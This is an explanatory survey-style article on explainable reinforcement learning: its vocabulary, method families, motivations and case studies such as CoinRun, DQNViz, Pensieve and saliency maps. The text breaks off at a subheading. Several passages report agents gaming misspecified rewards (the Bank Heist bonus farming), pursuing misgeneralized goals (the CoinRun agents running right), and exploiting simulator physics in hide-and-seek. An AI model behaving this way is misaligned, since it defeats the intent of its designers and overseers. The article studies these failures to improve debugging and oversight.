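# Explainable reinforcement learning: its purposes, methods and test environments

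## What explainable reinforcement learning covers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Agents that learned this way have beaten strong human players at Go, poker and many Atari video games. Most of these agents choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's numerical parameters why it produces one action rather than another. Explainable reinforcement learning, or XRL, is the study of how to make such agents understandable to people. Researchers either explain an agent's behaviour or build agents whose decision rules people can read directly.

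### The mountain car

The mountain car problem, a small task from around 1990, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A car sits in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. Its engine is too weak to climb the slope from a standing start, so it first has to back up the left-hand slope, then roll down and carry its speed up the other side, sometimes after several swings.

The *state* is the information the agent has about its situation before it acts, which here is the car's position and velocity. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts the position between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity between −0.07 and 0.07. Each episode, or attempt at the task, starts with the car at rest near the bottom of the valley. At each time step the agent chooses one of three *actions*: push left, push right or do nothing. In the standard version, which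 *Uniform State Abstraction For Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out, the *reward* is −1 after every action, and the episode ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps. The reward does not depend on the car's speed or on whether it climbs the left-hand slope.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. "Always push right" is a policy, and a bad one, because the car stalls partway up and the episode runs out. To compare policies, researchers use the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less:

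G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, the return in the mountain car task is the negative of the number of steps, so a higher return means a faster climb. The neural network in *Designing Interpretable Approximations* averaged a return of −154 over 100 episodes, or about 154 steps per climb.

The *Q-value* of an action in a given state, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the car has stalled halfway up the right-hand slope. Pushing right won't get it any higher. Pushing left moves it away from its goal but also sends it higher up the opposite slope for the next run, so pushing left has the higher Q-value under a good policy.

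Q-learning is an algorithm that estimates these values from experience. It starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step. If the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far the guess moves, and the term in brackets is the difference between the old guess and a better informed one. In an invented example, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. If the guess for pushing left is −100 and the best Q-value in the next state is −95, the better informed guess is −1 − 95 = −96, and the old one moves from −100 to −99.6. Over many episodes, these updates spread the advantage of reaching the hilltop backwards from the last steps of the climb to the early pushes that made it possible. The agent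 then picks the action with the highest Q-value.

Position and velocity vary continuously, so no table can hold an entry for every state. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the Q-values. Other algorithms train a network to output the action directly, or a probability for each action. Either kind of network can drive the car up the hill, but its output includes no reason for backing away from the goal.

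### How an agent differs from a classifier

Explainable AI developed mainly around classifiers, programs that assign an input such as a photograph to a category. Many XRL methods adapt tools made for classifiers. This works for one narrow question, which is what parts of a state influenced an action. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that if the state is treated as the input and the action as the label, a tool that finds which parts of a photograph influenced its label can also answer this question.

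Such an answer leaves out the purpose of the action. A user who is told that velocity mattered most when the car pushed left still does not know that the push was the start of a run-up. In *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Baier, Keane and colleagues' main complaint about borrowed methods is that they identify the features behind an action without showing how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective. The effect of a push may appear fifty steps later, and only in combination with the actions taken in between. For the same reason, Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, expect an explanation to cover a group of related actions, such as "these three moves avoided that penalty".

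The agent's choices also determine what it sees next. Methods for training classifiers normally assume that each example is independent of the others, but Bekkemoen (2023) notes in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)* that this assumption fails in reinforcement learning. An agent that never backs up the left-hand slope never experiences high speeds, so its Q-values for fast-moving states are guesses unsupported by data. Understanding its behaviour may therefore require knowing which states it has visited as well as what it now computes.

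Reinforcement learning also lacks labelled answers. When a classifier calls a dog a wolf, the label shows the error and gives the investigation a starting point. In the mountain car task, no label marks "left" as the correct action at step 12, and two quite different routes can take the same number of steps. Wells and Bednarz add that without human-labelled data linking observations to actions, it is hard to produce valid explanations in human terms. Users also have to work out which steps to ask about. Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, observe that an episode of Cart Pole, another simple task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, can last 500 steps, and a user has to find the interesting ones before an explanation of any single step is useful.

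### Actions, sequences and policies

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, classifies explanations of an agent by whether they address one action, a sequence of actions or the whole policy. An explanation of one action might give the reason the car pushed left in a particular state. An explanation of a sequence might show which of the 154 steps in this episode decided how long the climb took, and what would have happened after a different push at step 20. An explanation of the policy describes what the agent does in general and where it is weak. Many papers call explanations of one decision *local* and explanations of a policy *global*.

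Saulières counts 176 works on policies, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences. The last number is oddly small for a field about sequential decisions. Saulières attributes it to the influence of research on classifiers, where almost every method explains either one output or the whole model, which left researchers little to copy for explaining sequences.

The lead of policy explanations depends partly on how the works were counted. Of the 176 works, 88 give the policy a readable form, such as a decision tree or a formula. A person can also use a tree to explain one action, by following the branches that lead to it, but Saulières files these works under policies because the readable policy is their main result. About 30 of the 176 did not aim to explain anything; most are methods for faster or more general learning that happen to produce something readable. The three figures add up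 to more than the number of papers because some works count under two targets.

Baier and colleagues say a user may also need explanations of the learning algorithm and the environment. Milani and colleagues have a separate category for methods that trace behaviour to influential experiences in training. In the mountain car task, such a method might identify the first few episodes in which the car happened to reach the top.

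### Three families of methods

Methods also differ in what they require of the agent, and on that basis they fall into three families.

An *agnostic* method uses only the agent's inputs, outputs and observed behaviour, so it can in principle explain any agent. One widely used technique is to calculate Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants according to how much each adds to every possible subgroup. In XRL the participants are the features of the state. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) illustrates the calculation with an agent that sees two features, a direction and a distance, and chooses which way to turn.

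The same calculation works for the mountain car, again with invented numbers. Suppose the agent always pushes right in a certain state. Someone who knows only the car's velocity, and averages over the positions the car usually has at that velocity, would expect a push to the right with probability 0.9. Someone who knows only the position, or neither feature, would expect it with probability 0.5. Velocity adds 0.4 when it comes first (0.9 − 0.5) and 0.5 when it comes after position (1 − 0.5), so its share is the average, 0.45. Position adds 0 when it comes first and 0.1 when it comes after velocity, so its share is 0.05. The two shares sum to 0.5, the difference between the probability when both features are known and when neither is.

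In the example from *A Theoretical Framework*, direction and distance receive equal credit because either one is enough to identify the action in the states that the agent visits. Credit of this kind measures how much a feature reveals about the action, but the network's computation might depend on only one of the two.

An *ad hoc* method is built for one kind of agent or learning algorithm, whose internals it reads or alters. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018) presents a method that fits a tree to an agent's Q-values. For the mountain car, each leaf of the tree covers a range of positions and velocities and lists the average Q-value of each action there. One of the resulting rules describes a car that is moving very slowly up the left-hand hill. Pushing right has the highest Q-value, −29.4. According to the paper, this is because the car has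 almost stopped and a push to the right now builds momentum. The listed values also show how much worse the agent rates the other actions. The method cannot be used on an agent that outputs actions without computing Q-values.

An *intrinsic* method gives the agent a policy that people can read directly. *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming* (2017) searches for policies written as short formulas, by repeatedly varying and recombining candidates and keeping the better ones. The simplest formula it found for the mountain car has one term, the velocity, so the car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which is enough to reach the top. Somewhat longer formulas came close to a neural network on speed, with a median penalty of 41.8 against the network's 41.0. *BASIL* (2025), a more recent search for readable rules, produced a policy of five if-then rules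 with an average return of −88.7 on the standard task, where −110 usually counts as success. This figure comes from a single run. One of the five rules is to push right when the car is moving right, which is half of the one-term formula.

A policy like this needs no separate explanation, so there is no question of whether the explanation matches the agent. But few tasks have a solution that fits on one line, so the mountain car makes intrinsic methods look better than they would on most tasks.

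### Rival classifications

Surveys of the field classify its methods differently, and Saulières states that there is no consensus. The two most common distinctions come from explainable AI in general. The first is between *intrinsic* explanations, where the policy is readable by design, and *post hoc* explanations, produced after training. The second is between *model-specific* and *model-agnostic* methods. The three families correspond roughly to these pairs as follows.

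| Family | Intrinsic or post hoc | Model-specific or model-agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Agnostic | Post hoc | Model-agnostic |
| Ad hoc | Usually post hoc | Model-specific |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Neither label is needed, since there is no opaque model to explain |

The word "usually" is needed because some ad hoc methods intervene before training. For example, in reward decomposition, the designer splits the reward in advance into meaningful parts, such as fuel and safety, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each. The explanation is produced later, but it relies on these separate Q-values, which an agent trained in the ordinary way would not have.

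The line between agnostic and ad hoc methods is not sharp either. Bekkemoen and Langseth's ASAP method explains a trained mountain-car policy by grouping states in which the same features matter. In one group, the policy accelerates left based only on the car's velocity, not its position. The method uses states and action probabilities, which an observer can collect from outside the agent. But it also requires a differentiable policy, one for which we can compute how small changes in the input alter the output, and many agents don't meet this requirement.

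Readable copies of a policy are the hardest to classify, because their category and their merits depend on how people use them. In *distillation*, researchers train a simple model to imitate a complicated policy. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) gives a distilled rule for the mountain-car task that disagrees with the original agent in about 8.1% of states but still brings the car to the top in 99.8% of episodes. If the rule replaces the agent, it is an intrinsic policy and a very good one. If the original agent stays in charge and the rule is used to explain it, the rule is a post hoc explanation that is wrong in about one state in twelve.

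Several authors think that both standard distinctions miss what is particular to reinforcement learning. Milani and colleagues sort methods by the part of the agent they explain: the features behind single actions, the learning process and environment, or long-term behaviour. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that these categories overlap, because a policy written as a program explains both single actions and long-term behaviour. They instead divide methods by whether they explain the agent's model, the reward, the state or the task. Bekkemoen keeps the post hoc category but has two others, "interpretable agent" and "intrinsic explainability", where most surveys have one. *A Survey on Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* reserves *interpretability* for a property of the model itself and *explainability* for an operation carried out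 afterwards, while many other papers use the terms interchangeably.

"Ad hoc" is an uncommon name for methods built for one kind of agent, and a literature search for "model-specific" will be more successful. Milani and colleagues use "ad hoc" for the stories researchers make up about an agent after looking at a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most influenced the agent's choice. Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, uses it to criticize methods that lack a theoretical basis. The similar-looking term "ante-hoc" means explanation by design, as in *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, so it corresponds to the intrinsic family.

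### Origins

Researchers began working on explanations for expert systems, such as the medical program MYCIN, in the 1970s, before modern reinforcement learning. The early system most similar to today's methods is a simulated fighter pilot that Johnson described in 1994. To explain a past decision, the system went back to that moment, changed details of the situation one after another and recorded which changes led to a different action. The pilot had not learned by reinforcement, but Wells and Bednarz see clear similarities to current work. Its procedure would now be called agnostic, because it only requires presenting situations and observing the response.

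In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a programme on explainable AI that made the term popular. Milani and colleagues trace the recent interest in explaining reinforcement learning to this programme, which first focused on classifiers and similar systems and later widened its scope. Baier and colleagues are more critical of its influence, arguing that its early emphasis on single decisions led researchers to neglect sequences of decisions. The programme brought several researchers to reinforcement learning, including Greydanus (2017), a visiting researcher with the project at Oregon State University. Greydanus had trained agents to play Atari games at a superhuman level and then had to work out what they had learned. The resulting method blurs small patches of the screen and measures how much the agent's output changes. It became a model for later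 saliency maps.

The field grew quickly after that. Of the 25 papers that Wells and Bednarz reviewed, 4 date from 2017, 6 from 2018 and 15 from 2019. Bekkemoen's review includes 189 studies, mostly from 2017 to mid-2022. Saulières counts more than 250 works, with a cut-off in 2024, but this total is not directly comparable because it includes works that Bekkemoen would have excluded, such as studies of several agents acting together and methods that are readable only as a by-product. Of the 238 works that Saulières places fully within the field, 55 include a user study.

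## Why people want agents explained during training and after

An agent's return measures how well it does on the reward its designer wrote down, in the situations it has met so far, but people usually care about more than that. Bekkemoen's basic reason for wanting explanations is that the objective an agent learns leaves out the downsides of using it in the real world, often because nobody can express them as a formula.

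### Two faults behind a high score

Sometimes the reward is at fault. Rackspace's *Visualizing deep RL performance* describes an agent whose score in the Atari game Bank Heist rises during training, as if it were learning the game normally. In a video of its play, the car repeatedly collects the same bonus until it runs out of fuel. If the developer wanted an agent that plays the whole game, the score is a *misspecified* reward, because it rewards behaviour the developer did not want. But the agent may just not have found anything better yet, and the score curve looks the same in both cases.

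An agent can also learn a shortcut that works only where it trained, even when the reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) defines *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent acts capably in a new environment but earns little reward, apparently because it pursues a different objective from the intended one. A developer needs to replace a misspecified reward, but would do better to change the training situations if the goal has misgeneralized.

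### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few of them.

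Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the right end, next to a wall, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

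The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. A developer who saw only the 59% figure might conclude that the agent was looking for the coin and often failing to reach it.

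The fault is easy to fix once someone knows about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

It was harder to establish what the original agents were pursuing, because "go right" and "go to the end wall" both fit their behaviour. These agents have an *actor*, which chooses the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the return to expect from each state and guides the actor's training. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Saliency maps of the critic highlighted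 the end wall at least as much as the coin, but the researchers write that, judging from the maps alone, the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

They then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, but the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value being at the wall. An explanation based on the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. The decisive evidence came from changing the game and watching what the agent did.

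A low score in a changed environment can also mean that the agent has lost its skill. To separate this from a wrong goal, Langosco and colleagues compare two hypotheses about a run τ, meaning a sequence of states and actions. Either the run comes from an agent pursuing some reward R, or it comes from a "device" d, a rule chosen without regard to any reward:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

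The sums cover all candidate rewards and all candidate devices, and η is the weight each candidate has before anyone sees the run. The goal has misgeneralized if reward is low and p_agent is larger on average than p_device. In a small grid world, runs that headed reliably for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. Runs from a policy that had memorized one path and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the diagnosis for CoinRun relies on observing the agents.

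### During training: why has learning stalled?

Developers are the first to need explanations. Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2020), in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name debugging as one of the two main arguments for the field, alongside society's acceptance of the technology. When a deep reinforcement learning agent does badly, the cause may be the reward, the encoding of observations, the network or the learning algorithm, and a flat reward curve doesn't show which.

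Wang, Gou and colleagues (2019) built *DQNViz*, a visual tool for the training stage, and tried it on a deep Q-network learning the Atari game Breakout. The player moves a paddle left and right to bounce a ball against rows of bricks, which earn 1, 4 or 7 points each. The tool displays the training at four levels of detail, from statistics for the whole run down to short segments of play. Developers can also search the recorded actions for patterns, such as a move right followed by a move left at least five times in a row.

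The two unproductive patterns that stood out were *hesitating*, where the paddle moves back and forth without earning anything, and *repeating*, where the agent takes the same action again and again. *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application by Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019), two of whom helped create the tool, describes how the patterns helped to explain an anomaly. Training ran for 200 epochs, each with 250,000 training steps and 25,000 test steps. In epoch 37 the mix of rewards departed from the general trend, and the detailed view showed an agent that kept hesitating or staying still. The rewards had improved again by epoch 38. The developers could describe the agent's behavior in the bad epoch, but they still did not know what in the network had caused it.

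The tool was more informative about one setting, the rate of random actions. Agents like this one take some random actions to explore, and the developers kept the rate at 5% in their tests. They suspected that a well-trained agent no longer needed any, so they set the rate to zero. The agent played well for about 1,080 steps, lost a life and then did nothing for roughly 15,000 steps. There was no ball on the screen, and the agent did not use the action that launches a new one. The ordinary tests had hidden this weakness because a random action would eventually have launched the ball.

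The developers then replaced the constant rate of random actions with a rule that triggers a random action when the agent repeats a pattern without reward. Wang and colleagues report an average of 4,899 points in 25,000 steps with this rule, compared with 4,199 with 5% random actions and 3,781 with 2%. The rule helps a trained agent escape a trap but doesn't change the policy that led it there.

It is less clear how far the approach extends. Saldanha et al. (2019) object in *ReLVis* that DQNViz is specialized to one environment with a small set of discrete actions. Breakout has four actions, so an episode can be written as a string made from four symbols and searched like text. A robot arm's actions can't be written this way because its joint forces vary continuously.

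### Before release: should anyone rely on it?

The decision to release an agent often falls to someone who did not train it. Dethise, Canini and Kandula (2019), in *Cracking Open the Black Box*, took up this position with Pensieve, an agent that chooses the quality of streamed video. A video arrives in four-second chunks, and before each chunk Pensieve picks one of six bitrates: 300, 750, 1200, 1850, 2850 or 4300 kilobits per second (Kbps). It bases the choice on 25 numbers, including recent network speeds, the amount of video waiting in the buffer and the previous bitrate. Its total reward for a video is a measure of the viewer's experience:

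QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Here q(Rₙ) is the quality of chunk n, which the researchers set equal to its bitrate in megabits per second. Tₙ is the time the video stalls, and the last term penalizes changes in quality. With μ at 4.3, one second of stalling cancels out the quality of a chunk at the highest bitrate.

Dethise and colleagues ran the trained agent on 142 recordings of network conditions, which gave 6,816 decisions. It chose 750 Kbps 47% of the time and almost never chose 1200 or 2850 Kbps. The network was often fast enough for these two bitrates and too slow for the next one up, so the recorded conditions did not explain why the agent rarely chose them. Even on a simulated connection with a steady 1200 Kbps, the agent switched between other bitrates to approximate that speed.

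This apparent defect does little harm. The researchers compared the agent's average reward with an ideal one at many connection speeds, and the loss near the two neglected bitrates was no larger than elsewhere. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) confirms the pattern but judges it less favourably, because the agent's swings between 1850 and 4300 Kbps worsened the viewer's experience. Even so, a decision tree that imitated the agent, with extra examples of the missing bitrates, scored only about 1% higher on average. Someone deciding whether to release Pensieve could reasonably accept this quirk.

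The discovery came from counting the agent's outputs. Dethise and colleagues also used LIME, an explanation tool that approximates the network around a single decision with a weighted sum of its inputs. Three of the 25 inputs carried 71.5% of the weight: the previous bitrate, the buffer and the latest network speed. The researchers checked this by replacing the other 22 inputs with their average values, and the agent performed almost as well as before. They learned from LIME that a simpler agent would probably be enough, which they could not have learned from the counts.

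Neither result shows how the agent will behave in conditions it has not met, which is what matters most before release. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that Pensieve performs badly when the network differs from the one it trained on. The recordings that Dethise and colleagues used had similar speeds to the training data, so they were unlikely to expose this problem. Dethise and colleagues list what network operators would still want to know, including whether a small change in the input can cause a sudden drop in performance and whether the agent settles down when the connection is steady. They saw no way to guarantee such things in advance and thought the only option was to keep monitoring the agent in use. The same problem arises with robots, which developers usually train in simulation. As He, Lee and colleagues (2020) note in *DynamicsExplorer*,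 the resulting policy may fail in the real world.

### After release: prediction, intervention and accidents

Once an agent is in use, the people around it need to anticipate what it will do. Wells and Bednarz expect a robot to be more predictable, and so easier to work with, when people understand its reasons. An operator also has to know when to step in. Wells and Bednarz distinguish two errors here: *disuse*, when people fail to rely on a reliable system, and *misuse*, when they rely too much on an unreliable one. A good explanation should therefore match people's trust to the agent's reliability, even when that means lowering their trust.

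After an accident, investigators want to reconstruct why a robot or self-driving car acted as it did just beforehand. Designers need to know this to prevent another accident. Insurers and courts may need it to decide whether the car's decisions, some other part of the car or a third party was at fault. Companies may have reason to resist, because a detailed explanation can reveal commercially valuable information, as Wells and Bednarz point out.

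People affected by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation, for which Bekkemoen cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Heuillet and colleagues list five audiences for explanations: affected users, domain experts, developers, executives and regulators. The needs of the four groups most directly involved differ roughly as follows.

| Who | When | What they want to know | Main purpose |
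|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | During training and after failures | Why has learning stalled, and should the reward, the training situations or the settings change? | Debugging |
| Operator or domain expert | Before release and in daily use | When will the agent fail, and when should a person take over? | Control and justified trust |
| Affected person | After a decision | Why did the agent act this way towards me, and was it fair? | Accountability |
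| Regulator | Before approval and after accidents | Does the agent comply with the law, and who is responsible for the harm? | Accountability |

Some people want an agent explained so that they can learn about the task. Bekkemoen notes that researchers may build an agent to gain new insight into a problem, without intending to let it make decisions. Wells and Bednarz report that agents playing the Atari game Space Invaders used some of the same tactics as expert human players, such as destroying the right-most enemies first to slow the advance. In other games their strategies differed more from human play, so people might have more to learn from them. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents exploited the physics to get past walls that the developers had meant to be impassable. A developer would want to fix this, but a researcher looking for new strategies might find it the most interesting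 result.

How faithfully an explanation must reflect the agent's reasoning depends on which of these purposes it serves. If an explanation misleads a developer, the attempted repair will probably fail and the developer will look again. A player who learns a strategy from an agent can try it out, and if it wins, it hardly matters whether the agent really reasoned that way. Faithfulness matters most when an explanation is used to establish trust or accountability, because the reader is least able to test it. An inaccurate but plausible explanation can persuade an operator to rely on a bad agent, or a court to blame the wrong party, and nothing in the explanation reveals the mistake.

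### When testing, logs or proofs would do

Many of these needs do not obviously require an explanation. Researchers can expose the CoinRun agents' flaw by moving the coin and counting how often the agents miss it. To find out whether a new streaming agent is better than the old one, a company can assign viewers to the two at random and compare the results. According to *Learning in situ* (2019), Pensieve's developers tested a similar system on video traffic at Facebook and measured a 1.6% increase in bitrate, which they could do without understanding the network.

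Testing requires an idea of what to vary. The CoinRun researchers knew to move the coin because they had deliberately fixed its position in training. A developer with an unfamiliar agent faces hundreds of regularities in the training levels, and the agent might depend on any of them. An explanation can narrow the search. Saliency maps of the CoinRun critic would have pointed to the end wall as worth testing, although they also marked enemies and buzzsaws.

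*Formal verification* goes further than testing because it proves that a stated property holds for every input in a given range. Wells and Bednarz treat it as one strand of explainable reinforcement learning, but it can serve as an alternative to explanation. Both *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* (2026) use Pensieve as a case study. For example, an operator might require that the agent never choose the lowest bitrate when the buffer is full and the last eight chunks all arrived quickly. The verifier searches for an input that meets these conditions but leads to the lowest bitrate. Pensieve's network consists of weighted sums and units that output either their input or zero, so the verifier can split the problem into cases in which every calculation is linear. It either finds a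 counterexample or proves the property by ruling out every case. The number of cases can double with every unit, which makes large networks difficult to verify.

Such a proof is more useful than any explanation when people can state a safety requirement precisely. But somebody has to think of the requirement first. Probably nobody would have used a verifier to check whether Pensieve uses all six bitrates before Dethise and colleagues counted its choices. Other requirements are hard to formalize even though they are easy to say. For example, "Go to the coin wherever it is" would have to become a statement about the pixels of every possible CoinRun screen.

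An operator who mainly wants protection can instead use a backup policy. *Online Safety Assurance* pairs Pensieve with a simple default policy that chooses bitrates based on how full the buffer is and can take over when the learned agent becomes unreliable. The operator then needs a dependable signal for when to switch, but doesn't need an explanation of the agent's decisions.

Logs are the obvious tool for investigating accidents, and much of what DQNViz and Dethise and colleagues found came from well-organized logs. A log of a car's sensor readings and actions can show that it braked late, but not whether it would have braked in time if the pedestrian had been more visible. If investigators still have the trained agent, they can present the same moment again with that detail changed and see what it does, as Johnson's simulated fighter pilot did in 1994. This requires only a log and a copy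 of the agent, and it produces a counterfactual explanation, which identifies what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise.

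## Methods that treat the agent as a black box

In principle, an agnostic method can explain any agent. But many methods that researchers call agnostic need more than the agent's actions, as these four examples show.

| Technique | Question it answers | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation saliency | Which parts of the screen affect this choice? | The agent's score for each action, on any altered screen |
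| Shapley values | How much does each input feature contribute? | Action probabilities and a record of visited states; a simulator for some versions |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Which moments should a person watch? | Recordings of the agent and its Q-values |
| RACCER | What would have to differ for the agent to act otherwise? | The agent's choices and Q-values, and a simulator that can start from any state |

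### Perturbation saliency

Many early saliency maps of Atari agents used gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel becomes very slightly brighter or darker. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such maps hard to interpret. One likely reason is that changing a screen in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image that could never occur in the game. Covering part of the screen with a grey square can also mislead, because the square adds new edges and colours that the agent may respond to.

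Their method blurs a small patch instead, which removes detail and adds very little. It starts with a game screen I, shrunk to 80 by 80 grey pixels, and a blurred copy A of the same screen. Around a chosen point (i, j), it blends the two:

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. M is a mask with a value near 1 at the chosen point and near 0 more than a few pixels away, so the new screen is blurry at that point and unchanged elsewhere. If the ball in Pong is there, its position becomes less certain. The agent then processes both screens, and the saliency of the point is

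S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

where u is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities in its last step. In an invented example, the agent gives three actions scores of 2, 0.5 and 0, and blurring the ball changes them to 1, 1 and 0. The differences are 1, −0.5 and 0, so the saliency is ½ (1 + 0.25 + 0) = 0.625. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, or 256 points per screen, and coloured the screen according to the results. These agents also had a critic, and the researchers mapped its saliency in the same way, using the change in its estimate of the return.

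After seeing the maps, the researchers changed their minds about some agents they had already watched. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. It looked as if the agent was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming at the top. But as the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle and did not highlight the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a fully predictable opponent. Playing the agent against a different opponent would have tested this directly.

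In Space Invaders, it was unclear from the video whether the agent was aiming at individual targets or just firing at dense groups of enemies. The maps showed the actor responding to one particular alien before the shot, which suggests that it was aiming. Maps of half-trained agents showed no such focus.

The maps were also useful for studying agents that played badly. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents responded to the corridors they had cleared of dots, apparently using them to locate themselves, but ignored the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, and they found that the agent received zero when a ghost caught it, so the reward did not directly penalize being caught.

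For a more controlled test, the researchers built agents with a known fault. They added "hint pixels" at the top of the screen and used the pixels' brightness to encode the action that an expert agent would probably choose. One set of agents learned to imitate the expert with correct hints, and a control set learned with random ones. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at least as high as the human baseline. The researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play, but they could from the saliency maps in all three games, because only the agents with correct hints depended on the hint pixels.

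They then showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy. The numbers of students below correspond to the percentages in the paper.

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Overfitted agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

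The maps probably helped, although 13 students still did not give the correct answer. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so some students may have changed their minds because they were watching a second time. The fault was also unusually easy to recognize, since Breakout does not normally contain hint pixels. A map that highlighted the end wall in CoinRun would have looked far less suspicious.

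The formula squares the differences, which removes their direction, so the map does not show whether the ball made the agent more likely to move up or down. The method also blurs only the current screen, while these agents had a memory of earlier ones. A Pong agent could rely heavily on the ball's previous positions even if blurring the ball now has little effect. Greydanus and colleagues tried to measure the role of memory by shrinking the agent's memory values by 1%. The effect was largest just before the ball hit the paddle, but they note that the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

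A saliency map marks places on the screen, and the person looking at the map supplies the explanation of the agent's strategy. Later researchers have challenged many of these explanations.

### Shapley values

Blurring one patch at a time can miss information that appears on the screen twice. If either of two features is enough to determine the action, hiding one of them changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Shapley values avoid this mistake because the calculation covers every combination of features. The credit for feature i is

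φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every group C that does not contain i. The function v(C) gives the quantity to be explained, such as the probability of an action, when only the features in C are known. The second bracket is therefore the gain from adding feature i to the group. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. Together they give the average gain from revealing feature i, over all orders.

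In the earlier mountain-car example, the amount each feature added depended on the order. In the following simpler example, which also uses invented numbers, it does not.

| Known features | Probability of pushing right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 |
| Position | 0.6 |
| Velocity | 0.9 |
| Both | 1.0 |

Position adds 0.1 and velocity adds 0.4 in either order, so these are their credits, which add up to the whole rise from 0.5 to 1.0. In the earlier example, each feature added 0.1 more when it came second, and averaging over the two orders split that extra 0.1 equally between them.

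The main argument for this formula is that it is the only rule that meets four conditions, which *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* restates for agents. The credits must add up to the total change. Two features that add the same amount to every group must get equal credit, and a feature that never adds anything must get none. If an agent follows one policy with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7, a feature's credit must be 0.3 times its credit under the first policy plus 0.7 times its credit under the second.

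The results can still be surprising. In the paper's example, a parliament has 100 seats, with two parties holding 49 each and a third holding 2. Any two parties can form a majority and none can alone, so each gets a third of the credit.

#### Filling in the unknown features

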